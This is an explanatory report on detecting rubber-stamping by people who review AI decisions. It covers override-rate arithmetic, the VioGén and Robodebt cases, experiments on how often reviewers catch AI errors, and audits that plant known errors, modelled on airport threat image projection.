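# Randomized spot audits to detect rubber-stamping in human review of AI decisions

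## What rubber-stamping is and why approval records do not show it

In human review of AI decisions, a person, called the reviewer, must approve or reject each of an AI system's outputs before it takes effect. Welfare agencies, hospitals, recruiters and lenders use human review on the theory that software can do most of the work while a person catches its mistakes. In a spot audit, an auditor examines the reviewer's work to find out whether the reviewer really checks the outputs and catches mistakes.

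Rubber-stamping means approving AI outputs without examining them enough to notice an error the reviewer could have found. In a benefits office, for example, an AI system might read each claim and recommend an award. The reviewer has to compare the recommendation with the claim form and the claimant's payslips before approving, rejecting or correcting it. A reviewer who only glances at the file is still rubber-stamping if finding the wrong figure required a closer look. Approving an error that nothing in the file would have revealed does not count. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, makes a similar distinction between "ceremonial" review, which is formal sign-off, and substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. According to the framework, review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do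 or the output reads fluently enough.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. It is one cause of rubber-stamping, but each can occur without the other. A bored reviewer with a quota may approve files without checking them even though he thinks the software is bad. Another may read every payslip, see that one contradicts the recommendation, and assume the computer has a good reason for it. Automation bias matters legally because a decision remains automated in effect when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as summarized in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay alert to automation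 bias and to override the output.

### Three reasons for a missed error

A missed error is a wrong AI output that the reviewer approved. Suppose the AI system mistakes a claimant's one-off holiday payment for a monthly wage and recommends cutting their benefit, and the reviewer approves the cut. This could have happened in three quite different ways.

The reviewer may have approved the decision without opening the payslip, which was one click away and labelled the payment correctly. This is rubber-stamping, though the reviewer may have a good excuse if someone else designed the job to allow ninety seconds for a file that needs ten minutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest and slowest form of human control, and one that degrades into rubber-stamping when reviewers have to get through many cases quickly.

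Perhaps the reviewer looked but could not have known, because the payslip was missing or gave an amount with no description. More diligence would not have helped. The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight: access to the relevant information, a means of intervening, the power to use it, and intentions that fit the role.

A reviewer may also approve a decision despite seeing the error, because they lack the time or authority to act. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used a profiling algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers could formally override the category, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. An adviser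 in such an office might notice every mistake without correcting any. Even without pressure from managers, fear of blame can discourage overrides, because a reviewer who wrongly overrides the system has to explain it, whereas one who wrongly agrees with the system is usually not alone in the error.

All three stories produce the same record, an approval with a name and a time. Careful reviewers also sometimes miss errors, so a single miss is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, and an auditor needs to know the rate at which a reviewer misses them.

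### The arithmetic of the override rate

The rate that an office already has is the override rate, the share of all AI outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes, rightly or wrongly. Three other quantities produce it. The AI error rate, *e*, is the share of AI outputs reaching the reviewer that are wrong. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Every override is either a catch or a false override, so:

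override rate = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

The office can observe the left-hand side of the equation, but it does not know any of the three quantities on the right, and one equation is not enough to determine them.

Give the benefits office 40 reviewers, each of whom handles 500 AI recommendations a month, which makes 20,000 in all. The override rate is 1%, or 200 overrides a month, five per reviewer. Assume for simplicity that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, so *f* = 0. Then at least these three offices would all report the same 1%:

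| Case | AI error rate (*e*) | Catch rate (*d*) | Wrong outputs a month | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100% | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| B | 2% | 50% | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |

The manager's dashboard is the same in case A, where the reviewers are flawless, and case C, where they miss nine errors out of ten. In case C, 1,800 claimants a month get a wrong decision that a reviewer has signed.

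Dropping the assumption about *f* lowers the estimated catch rate. If the AI error rate stays at 2% but reviewers wrongly reject one correct recommendation in 200, then 98 of the month's 200 overrides are false. Only 102 are real catches, and the catch rate falls from 50% to about 26%. A reviewer could even reject one file in every hundred at random, without reading any of them, and the override rate would still be 1% whatever the AI error rate was. A minimum override quota would therefore be a poor remedy, because reviewers could meet it without opening a payslip.

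The override rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate, *d*. At best, every override corrects an error, so *d* cannot be higher than the override rate divided by the AI system's error rate, *e*. If other evidence shows that the system is wrong 10% of the time, a 1% override rate means that reviewers catch at most a tenth of its errors. If the system is sometimes wrong and nobody has ever overridden it, the catch rate so far is zero. But the office needs *e* to calculate the ceiling, and it cannot get *e* from its own approvals, because those are the judgements in doubt.

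Changes in the override rate are also hard to interpret. A fall from 2% to 1% over a year might mean that the software improved or that reviewers stopped checking carefully. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking correction rates, reasons for rejections and review times. It warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, so it also recommends qualitative review of cases.

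An override count can also include both reworded letters to claimants and reversed awards, since both change the output. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording how people and AI agents work together, gives each override an optional flag that records whether the person reworded the same decision or substituted a different one. If 150 of the benefits office's 200 overrides were rewordings, its reviewers changed only 50 decisions, and all the catch rates in the table would need to be divided by four.

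### Review times and sign-off logs

Time stamps are better evidence of rubber-stamping than override counts. A reviewer with 500 files and 150 working hours in the month has 18 minutes for each file. If the log shows a typical approval after twenty seconds, on files with six pages of payslips, then the reviewer is not reading the payslips. A log full of 18-minute reviews establishes much less, because the recorded time can include phone calls or time spent looking at a file without reading it.

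Whether a short review time suggests rubber-stamping depends on the task. In an example from the EDPS, a reviewer can quickly confirm a system's label that an image shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether the image shows a traffic offence. A benefits file with one employer and a round monthly salary may need only a minute. A suspiciously short time is therefore a reason to pull the file and check it before drawing a conclusion.

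Sign-off logs are the weakest of the three records because they show only that someone with the reviewer's password pressed a button. Some organisations ask for written reasons, usually when the reviewer disagrees with the AI system, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for them when the reviewer agrees as well. Thoughtless approval then takes more effort, though a reviewer in a hurry can paste in the AI system's own explanation. The paper also recommends auditing a sample of agreements, which is necessary because every missed error is in a file the reviewer approved. An auditor who studies only the 200 overrides in the benefits office will find none of these errors, because they are all among the other 19,800 files.

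### VioGén and Robodebt

VioGén is the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for assessing the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will do so again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire and the software adds up the weighted answers. This is much simpler than most of what people now call AI, but the review step is the same. The system recommends one of five protection levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", and the police decide which level to apply (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2021, *A Twist in Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Tools*). Women with lower scores mainly get follow-up calls, while higher scores bring patrols and tracking of the aggressor's movements, and extreme scores bring 24-hour surveillance, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024).

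*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, reports that officers left the system's score unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas could not measure this itself because the ministry never granted it access to the data. It took the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, which predates the version of the questionnaire that Eticas examined. Eticas concludes that officers are "delegating their agency onto the system". They may well be, but the override rate would be 5% if the system were wrong once in twenty cases and officers caught every error, or if it were wrong once in four and they caught only a fifth of its errors.

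The figure is also harder to interpret because officers can raise the score but never lower it. If an officer thinks a score is too high, the case is still logged as agreement. The catch rate for scores that are too high is therefore zero, however attentive the officers are.

How often VioGén was wrong also depends on what "wrong" means. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Interior Ministry, tested a machine-learning model on the records of 46,047 new cases. They found that it would have corrected more than 25% of the cases to which VioGén had given too little protection. However, they based the right level of protection on when the man went on to reoffend, which no officer could have known at the time of the assessment. A reviewer therefore could not have known about some of these errors, and neither the 95% nor the 25% shows how many.

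Eticas, citing Estévez Mendoza (2020), reports that officers relied more on the automated scores when the pandemic increased their workload. This is more telling than the 95% figure, because if agreement rises with workload, lack of time is a plausible reason. The evidence is still only suggestive, since the mix of cases may have changed in the same months.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is the standard cautionary example of throughput targets. Software compared the income employers reported to the tax office with the income welfare recipients declared. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the software spread the employer's figure evenly across fortnights and raised a debt for any apparent overpayment. If the employer's return covered the whole year, someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and properly claimed benefits for the other six could appear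 to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that prioritized volume over accuracy.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) found the same priorities among the scheme's top decision-makers. They measured "success" by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved, according to passages that an advocacy group reproduces in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. A pilot had already implied that, at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would raise debts that were probably inaccurate. The minister nevertheless received reports of unprecedented numbers of compliance reviews, a count that would rise just as fast if most of the results were wrong.

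Robodebt is an imperfect example of rubber-stamping, though. The Commission also found that the scheme was designed to minimize human involvement, so many debts probably had no reviewer at all. Some staff who saw errors also say they could not fix them. The New Daily's *Centrelink officers told to chase debts they know are wrong* (2017) reported an anonymous letter from a compliance officer at Centrelink, the welfare agency, alleging that managers had directed staff not to fix errors even when they had evidence, and that staff who fixed them had their work rejected. The department denied the claims. The Commission later described a similar complaint from a Centrelink worker, called the department's public dismissal of it "specious", and took the later introduction of a manual check as tacit confirmation of some of the staff's concerns. An auditor with only the approval records would have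 classed these officers as rubber-stampers.

### What an audit would have to measure

If case B is true at the benefits office but nobody there knows it, the office needs evidence from outside its own approval records to find out. There are three established ways to get it.

The auditor can estimate the catch rate *d* by planting errors in the review queue, using wrong outputs whose right answers the auditor already knows. Out of 20 planted errors, reviewers would stop all 20 in case A, about ten in case B and about two in case C. Random re-review, a second check of finished decisions drawn by chance, estimates the share of all decisions that are missed errors, *e*·(1 − *d*). That share is zero in case A, 1% in case B and 9% in case C. A blind second opinion estimates the AI error rate *e*. Someone judges the same case without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's, and a senior person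 or panel then settles the disagreements (adjudication).

The blindness matters because a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer makes errors independently of the machine. Ghanem (2026) makes this point in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI systems that write, defend and test software. The benefits office's 40 reviewers make 20,000 judgements a month, and each one starts with the AI system's answer on the screen.

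## How many AI errors reviewers catch in experiments

Experiments can measure the catch rate, *d*, directly because the researchers know which AI answers are wrong, whereas in an office nobody does. The researchers take cases with known answers, attach a wrong AI answer to some of them, and count how many participants reject it. In the experiments below, *d* ranges from about 20% to about 80%, and much of that variation has identifiable causes.

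### Caseworkers and doctors

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the benefits office. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. Thirty-one caseworkers saw only the questions and got 49% right. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

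Even the worst chatbots raised the caseworkers' average score by about eight percentage points, but on easy questions, where unaided caseworkers did best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Even if unaided accuracy on those questions had been 100%, it would have fallen to 33%, so at most one caseworker in three gave the right answer against the chatbot's advice. A few more may have rejected the advice but picked a different wrong answer, which would still count as a catch.

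The caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions where the chatbot was always correct, they scored 65%, up from 22% unaided, so their false override rate was 35%. Reviewers who did the same at work would override more than a third of their hard files, whereas Spanish police changed only 5% of VioGén's scores. The format probably explains part of the difference, because the caseworkers had to choose an answer to every question, while a reviewer with a queue can just press "approve".

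Doctors did about as badly when they edited AI drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix the errors adequately, a catch rate of 25–35%. The physicians sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, so roughly three in ten went out with edits that left the error in place. An office that counts every edit as an override would have recorded those edits as evidence of careful review.

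*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial from Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group's first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the group given error-free recommendations.

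If those averages cover all six cases and the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the physicians were right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. This figure only approximates a catch rate, because consulting the AI was optional and some physicians may never have read the bad advice. The trial shows that trained physicians are vulnerable to flawed advice, but it can't show whether the training helped because it had no untrained group.

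In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. When it was right, both groups chose the correct rating about 80% of the time.

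### Obvious errors and errors that need a rule

How many errors reviewers catch depends heavily on what is wrong with the output. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse-gas reports, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a proposed figure, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. The first three were part of the experimental set-up. The researchers scored the other seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

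Participants caught 82% of the typing errors, such as one digit mistaken for another, and about 77% of the errors where the figure came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors they could find only by applying a reporting rule, even though the rules were at the bottom of the screen.

The same reviewers can therefore have very different catch rates in different months. If nine in ten of the AI system's errors were typos and the rest were rule errors, these participants would catch about 77% of all errors. With an even split, they would catch about 57%, even if they were just as careful. In the benefits office, the AI system's error of treating a one-off holiday payment as a monthly wage is one of the harder ones to catch, because the amount in the recommendation matches the amount on the payslip.

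Difficulty also leads reviewers to override correct answers. One of the proposed figures was correct, but recognizing this required knowing the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so they cannot say how much of the 31% is due to the AI and how much to the difficulty of the rules. Gosciak and colleagues did have such a group, and its 22% on hard questions is a warning for auditors. Before blaming a reviewer for a miss, an auditor needs to know how often comparable people get the same file right without AI suggestions.

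### Effort, attitudes and bonuses

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Participants who had to type corrections flagged fewer figures. They missed more of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

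The effect of a tedious correction form would not cancel out in the same way in an office where errors are rare. In case B at the benefits office, where 400 recommendations a month are wrong, a one-point fall in both the catch rate and the false override rate means reviewers miss four more errors but reject 196 fewer correct recommendations. The form could therefore reduce total mistakes while letting more of the AI system's errors through, and an office that monitored only overall accuracy would think it was an improvement. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct the ones they flag, so that disagreeing takes the first group no extra work.

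Participants' attitudes toward AI were the best predictor of their performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The sceptics caught more errors than the enthusiasts. They also wrongly rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, because attitudes can't be randomly assigned, and more than half of the participants did not take the survey.

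Offering half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, so early errors did not make people more vigilant.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, got a different result with a different kind of bonus. Their 1,372 participants solved reasoning puzzles, most with access to a chatbot whose answers the researchers secretly made right or wrong. In the first of three experiments, accuracy rose 25 percentage points above the unaided level when the chatbot was right and fell 15 points below it when the chatbot was wrong. In the third, half of the 450 participants received 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The share who rejected faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%, according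 to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The feedback may well have mattered more, since a bonus alone had no effect in Beck and colleagues' study. But the two studies also differed in their tasks and in the odds of winning the bonus. Reviewers in the benefits office get very little such feedback, and usually don't hear about it when they approve a wrong award.

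### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. They listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but in the experiment it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

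Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before classifying the recording. The other half classified it first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers expected the second group to catch more errors, but in the last block, where accuracy equals the catch rate, it caught 52% of the AI's errors and the first group caught 65%. Random guessing would have caught 50%, because there were only two possible answers.

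This result is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and their individual scores varied widely. The last block also had a second fault, a picture of the sound wave that did not match the recording, and every participant went through the blocks in the same order. The result still counts against treating the procedure as a dependable fix.

When participants judged before seeing the AI's answer, their first answers did not get worse as the AI did. From the second block onwards, these first answers were better than the ones they gave with the AI's help. Some physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer. Participants also became less confident in their first answers, though these were as good as before. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when asked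 directly about changes. An organisation that relies on its reviewers to report a failing AI system may therefore learn of the failure late.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often physicians abandon a correct answer when an AI gives a wrong one. They had 46 dermatology physicians each answer 16 questions unaided, then look at the answer and citations from CORA, a language model that retrieves medical sources. The errors were ones CORA made itself. With its help, the physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of those cases (65%).

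Physicians were much more likely to keep their own answer when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's wrong one (23 of 25) than when they thought at least one did (8 of 23). Nobody randomized the citations, so errors with convincing citations may also have been more convincing in other ways. Still, these physicians had examined and rated the evidence, unlike a reviewer who approves a file unread. Explanations may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

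Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer can still work well when the AI is usually right. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, both as a first opinion and as a second opinion. For an auditor, though, the procedure is useful mainly because it leaves a record of the reviewer's first answer, so the auditor can see whether the reviewer missed the error or found the right answer and then abandoned it.

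### Errors in plain sight

Another way to rule out inability is to make the error obvious to anyone who looks. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with five answers, a checklist marking each answer as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw a checklist with four correct answers, which made the fair grade 8 and the proposal too low, while others saw one with a single correct answer, which made the fair grade 2 and the proposal too high. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked for the teacher's own grade.

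The outcome was the gap between the teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the proposed 5 unchanged would have a gap of three points. When the proposal was too harsh, the average gap was about 1.4 points if it was labeled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

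Everyone had the same checklist, so the label's effect can't be explained by teachers being unable to see the error. But most of the shortfall in correcting the harsh error was also there when it was attributed to a colleague, and the AI label made it somewhat worse. The experiment also can't distinguish teachers who never counted the ticks from those who counted them and deferred anyway. Timing them might not have helped, because participants in *Bias in the Loop* spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it rightly or wrongly, although those who were slower overall caught more errors.

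Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to how competent teachers thought the grader was. This explanation is shaky because they asked about competence only after the grading, and teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both scenarios. Megalokonomou told PsyPost that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". This can be consistent with Beck and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding, because sceptics may check an AI more carefully than enthusiasts do while a group that is sceptical on average still defers to it too much. The label effect was clear only among the teachers who were most confident with technology, though the differences between subgroups are uncertain. A manager should not assume that reviewers who complain about the software are checking its work.

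Other experiments give less reason to worry about whether advice is labeled as AI or which kind of error the AI makes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate medical advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labeled as AI. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, non-experts doing a simulated medical task were about equally willing to follow an AI that made false positives and one that made false negatives. There is much stronger evidence that seeing a wrong answer does harm than that knowing it came from a machine adds to the harm.

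### From the laboratory to the benefits office

The benefits office could plan on its reviewers catching between 25% and 80% of the AI system's errors, and perhaps a third of those that require applying a rule. With 400 wrong recommendations a month, reviewers would miss between 80 and 300. A measured catch rate of 10%, as in case C, would be lower than in any of these experiments, and would give the office reason to look for causes beyond ordinary human weakness, such as impossible quotas or managers who discourage overrides.

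The range is only a starting point, because participants in experiments have little at stake and their mistakes don't affect real claimants. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, but they might also add to the fear of blame that discourages overrides. Real reviewers can also often look up a rule or phone a colleague, whereas Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers in their study not to use outside tools.

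The experiments are also too short, at ten tables or 40 heart sounds, to show what happens to someone who reviews 500 files a month for a year. Beck and colleagues warn that fatigue may not have had time to set in. Schlicker and colleagues warn that long reliance on an accurate system may increase trust in it while eroding the skills needed to notice its mistakes. Attention lapses even in short studies. In the SNAP experiment, 37% of the caseworkers failed an attention check, and the researchers kept them in the main analysis because real caseworkers are distracted too.

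The biggest difference between these experiments and everyday review is probably how rare errors are. The AI was wrong in three out of six cases for the Pakistani physicians who got flawed advice, and in four out of 18 for the American ones. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect, so catch rates in these experiments are probably higher than they would be with an AI system that is rarely wrong. The Pakistani physicians got three wrong recommendations in 75 minutes, while a reviewer in the benefits office, with an AI system that is wrong 2% of the time, gets one about every two working days.

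## Planting known errors in the review queue

Planting known errors lets an auditor estimate how often reviewers catch errors without finding any of the AI system's own mistakes. The UK's data protection regulator suggests a similar test, which it calls "mystery shopping", and airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for more than twenty years.

If the planted errors are easier to spot than the AI system's own errors, the office will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Most of the work therefore goes into choosing and building the planted errors.

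### Choosing and building the errors

The auditor first lists the kinds of error that would do real damage if a reviewer missed them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on drafts containing company figures, plants five kinds: a figure from an out-of-date period, a year-to-date figure, another company's figure, transposed digits, and a wrong numerator. At the benefits office, the AI system might similarly use last year's wage, read the year-to-date total on a payslip as one month's pay, or use another claimant's payslip.

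The list should also include things the AI system leaves out. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* and had a range of AI systems review them. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. People may well have the same weakness. A reviewer who checks every line of a recommendation against the payslips can still miss a second job that the recommendation doesn't mention.

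*Bias in the Loop* showed that reviewers catch far more typing errors than errors that require a rule to detect, so an auditor who plants mostly typos will get a misleadingly high catch rate. One solution is to plant equal numbers of each type and weight the catch rates by each type's share of the AI system's real errors. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted typos and 30% of planted rule errors. The simple average is 55%, but if three-quarters of the system's real errors involve rules, the weighted catch rate is about 43%.

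The real mix of AI errors is hard to determine. Past overrides contain only the errors that reviewers caught, so planted errors drawn from them will be too easy to catch. Appeals and second checks of approved files turn up some of the errors that reviewers missed, but appeals underrepresent overpayments because few claimants contest them.

The safest way to plant an error is to copy a mistake the AI system has made onto a similar file. If the auditor invents an error instead, the rest of the output has to match it. For example, if the recommendation gives the monthly wage as 1,900 but the explanation still gives 1,400, a reviewer can spot the contradiction without opening the payslip. The auditor can avoid this by giving the system the wrong figure and having it write the explanation.

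Experts then need to confirm that a careful reviewer could find the error, because missing an undetectable one is not rubber-stamping. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models notice flaws in the design of machine-learning experiments, uses a two-stage check. Human experts see the original design and the tampered one side by side and choose the sounder one, or "unclear". They learn what the flaw was only after choosing, and then judge whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. This order makes sense because almost any error looks obvious once someone has pointed it out.

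But a side-by-side comparison is easier than a reviewer's job, because the difference between the two versions shows where the flaw is. The benefits office would do better to give a few experienced caseworkers only the file with the wrong recommendation, along with the usual documents and the usual 18 minutes. If most of them miss the error, missing it should not count against a reviewer. Ghanem also recommends measuring how many planted faults each reviewer catches unaided, as a test of competence. This helps the auditor tell a reviewer who can't do the task from one who has stopped doing it.

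### Inserting, stopping and scoring them

The errors should arrive at random. If every recommendation in the benefits office has a 1% chance of being a planted error, each reviewer gets about five a month with no pattern to learn. A batch planted on the first Monday of each month would mostly measure how carefully reviewers work that day.

The auditor can either change the AI system's recommendation on a live claim or add a complete file prepared in advance. A live claim is realistic because everything else in it is genuine, but the claimant must wait during the test, and the correct recommendation still needs a proper review afterwards. A prepared file delays nobody's benefit, and experts can vet all of it beforehand, but a reviewer who tries to phone the claimant may discover that the person doesn't exist.

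The software must hold the decision on each planted item before it triggers a payment or a letter, whatever the reviewer chooses. The auditor should test this hold before planting anything and account for every planted item each day. If one escapes, a claimant will be subject to a wrong decision that the office created deliberately. The office must also exclude planted items from its statistics and from any data it uses to retrain the AI system, or each missed error will train the system to treat the wrong answer as correct.

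The share of planted errors a reviewer catches is a poor measure on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches them all. Suppose two reviewers each check 500 files, ten of which are wrong. The first catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct files, so she stops eight errors and makes 49 false overrides. The second catches 60% and wrongly rejects 1%, so he stops six errors and makes about five false overrides. An auditor who looked only at the planted errors would send the second reviewer for retraining, and the office might lose its better reviewer.

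The auditor can also plant correct items to measure false overrides. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used two sets of test papers, each with 45 copies containing planted errors and 15 clean copies. The researchers checked which complaints about the clean copies were mistaken, rather than counting them all as false alarms. The benefits office would need to do the same, since a file that the auditor believes to be correct may contain a real error. A simpler option is for a senior caseworker to read all 200 of the month's overrides, since every false override is among them.

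The auditor also has to decide what counts as catching a planted error. A reviewer who sends a file back because of a misspelt address has not caught the wrong wage. In the same peer-review benchmark, three AI models judged whether each review had identified the specific error in the paper, and they were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 judgements. An office can usually settle the question by adding a box to the rejection form where the reviewer states what is wrong.

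An advantage of planted errors is that the auditor knows which document exposes each one, so the system's log can show whether the reviewer opened it. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer missed errors only when it hadn't looked up a line that exposed them. It fixed the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which it looked one up. It caught about a third of the errors with one look-up per draft and all of them with nine. People are less consistent, and the Greek teachers left harsh grades too low even with the ticked checklist in front of them. The log helps the auditor tell a reviewer who never opened a payslip from one who opened it and misread it, and the two need different help.

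The last step is a debrief, in which the auditor tells the reviewer which item was planted, shows them the document that exposed the error and asks what happened. The reviewer may have seen the error and approved it anyway because their manager dislikes overrides, which the score would not show. The reviewer may also show that the planted answer was defensible, in which case the auditor should remove the item from the score.

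### Threat image projection at airports

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which hardly any passengers carry. Threat image projection (TIP) is software that adds a picture of one of these items to the X-ray of a real bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. If the threat was projected, the machine immediately indicates this, and the screener has to inspect the same bag again without it. Otherwise, staff examine the bag further. The test therefore never replaces the real inspection.

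This is the airport version of altering a live claim. The software can also show a complete image of a different bag with a threat already inside, which corresponds to the prepared file. Airports can remove unrealistic images in advance and include harmless bags to measure false alarms. But they can use these images only where the screener can't see the actual bags, because the image would not match the bag on the belt.

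The EU aviation security rules on EUR-Lex (2023) require the projected threats to appear in varying positions, with no hint to the screener that one is coming. The machine must display a message after a hit, a miss or a false alarm, and when a projection fails in a way the screener can see. After a hit or a miss, the message appears with the image and stays until the screener clears it. Screeners log in individually, and the system must be able to keep their results for at least 12 months.

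The same rules are meant to keep screeners from memorizing the images. If an airport uses projection for its screeners' regular training, the library must have at least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 different threat articles. If the system shows images of complete bags, it should reasonably ensure that no screener sees the same one twice within 12 months. An agency that gives a benefits reviewer five planted errors a month would need 60 different ones a year to meet that standard, and more if reviewers discuss them with each other.

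Screeners at many airports must also meet a minimum hit rate. Those who fall below it must do remedial training and pass an image test before they can return to screening, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain, citing the EU rules, in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The published rules on TIP do not give the minimum. They require employers to evaluate each screener every six months, share the results with them and use these to plan further training, but leave other detailed requirements to a separate decision. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) justified keeping such requirements secret on the grounds that publishing them could help people get round security controls. A benefits office has no comparable reason to hide its minimum hit rate from reviewers.

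European airports also combine planted images with other checks. Since January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required every screener who operates an X-ray machine to pass a standardized image test and either a theory test or an interview to be recertified. Screeners also need either a practical test or an evaluation of their performance on the job.

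#### How realistic the planted threats are

To test realism, Riz à Porta and colleagues first interviewed nine screeners, who see the images every day, about how they could tell that a threat was projected. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others floated at an odd angle in a neatly packed bag. The screeners also complained that some threats appeared where no terrorist would put them, like a gun lying on top of a small purse.

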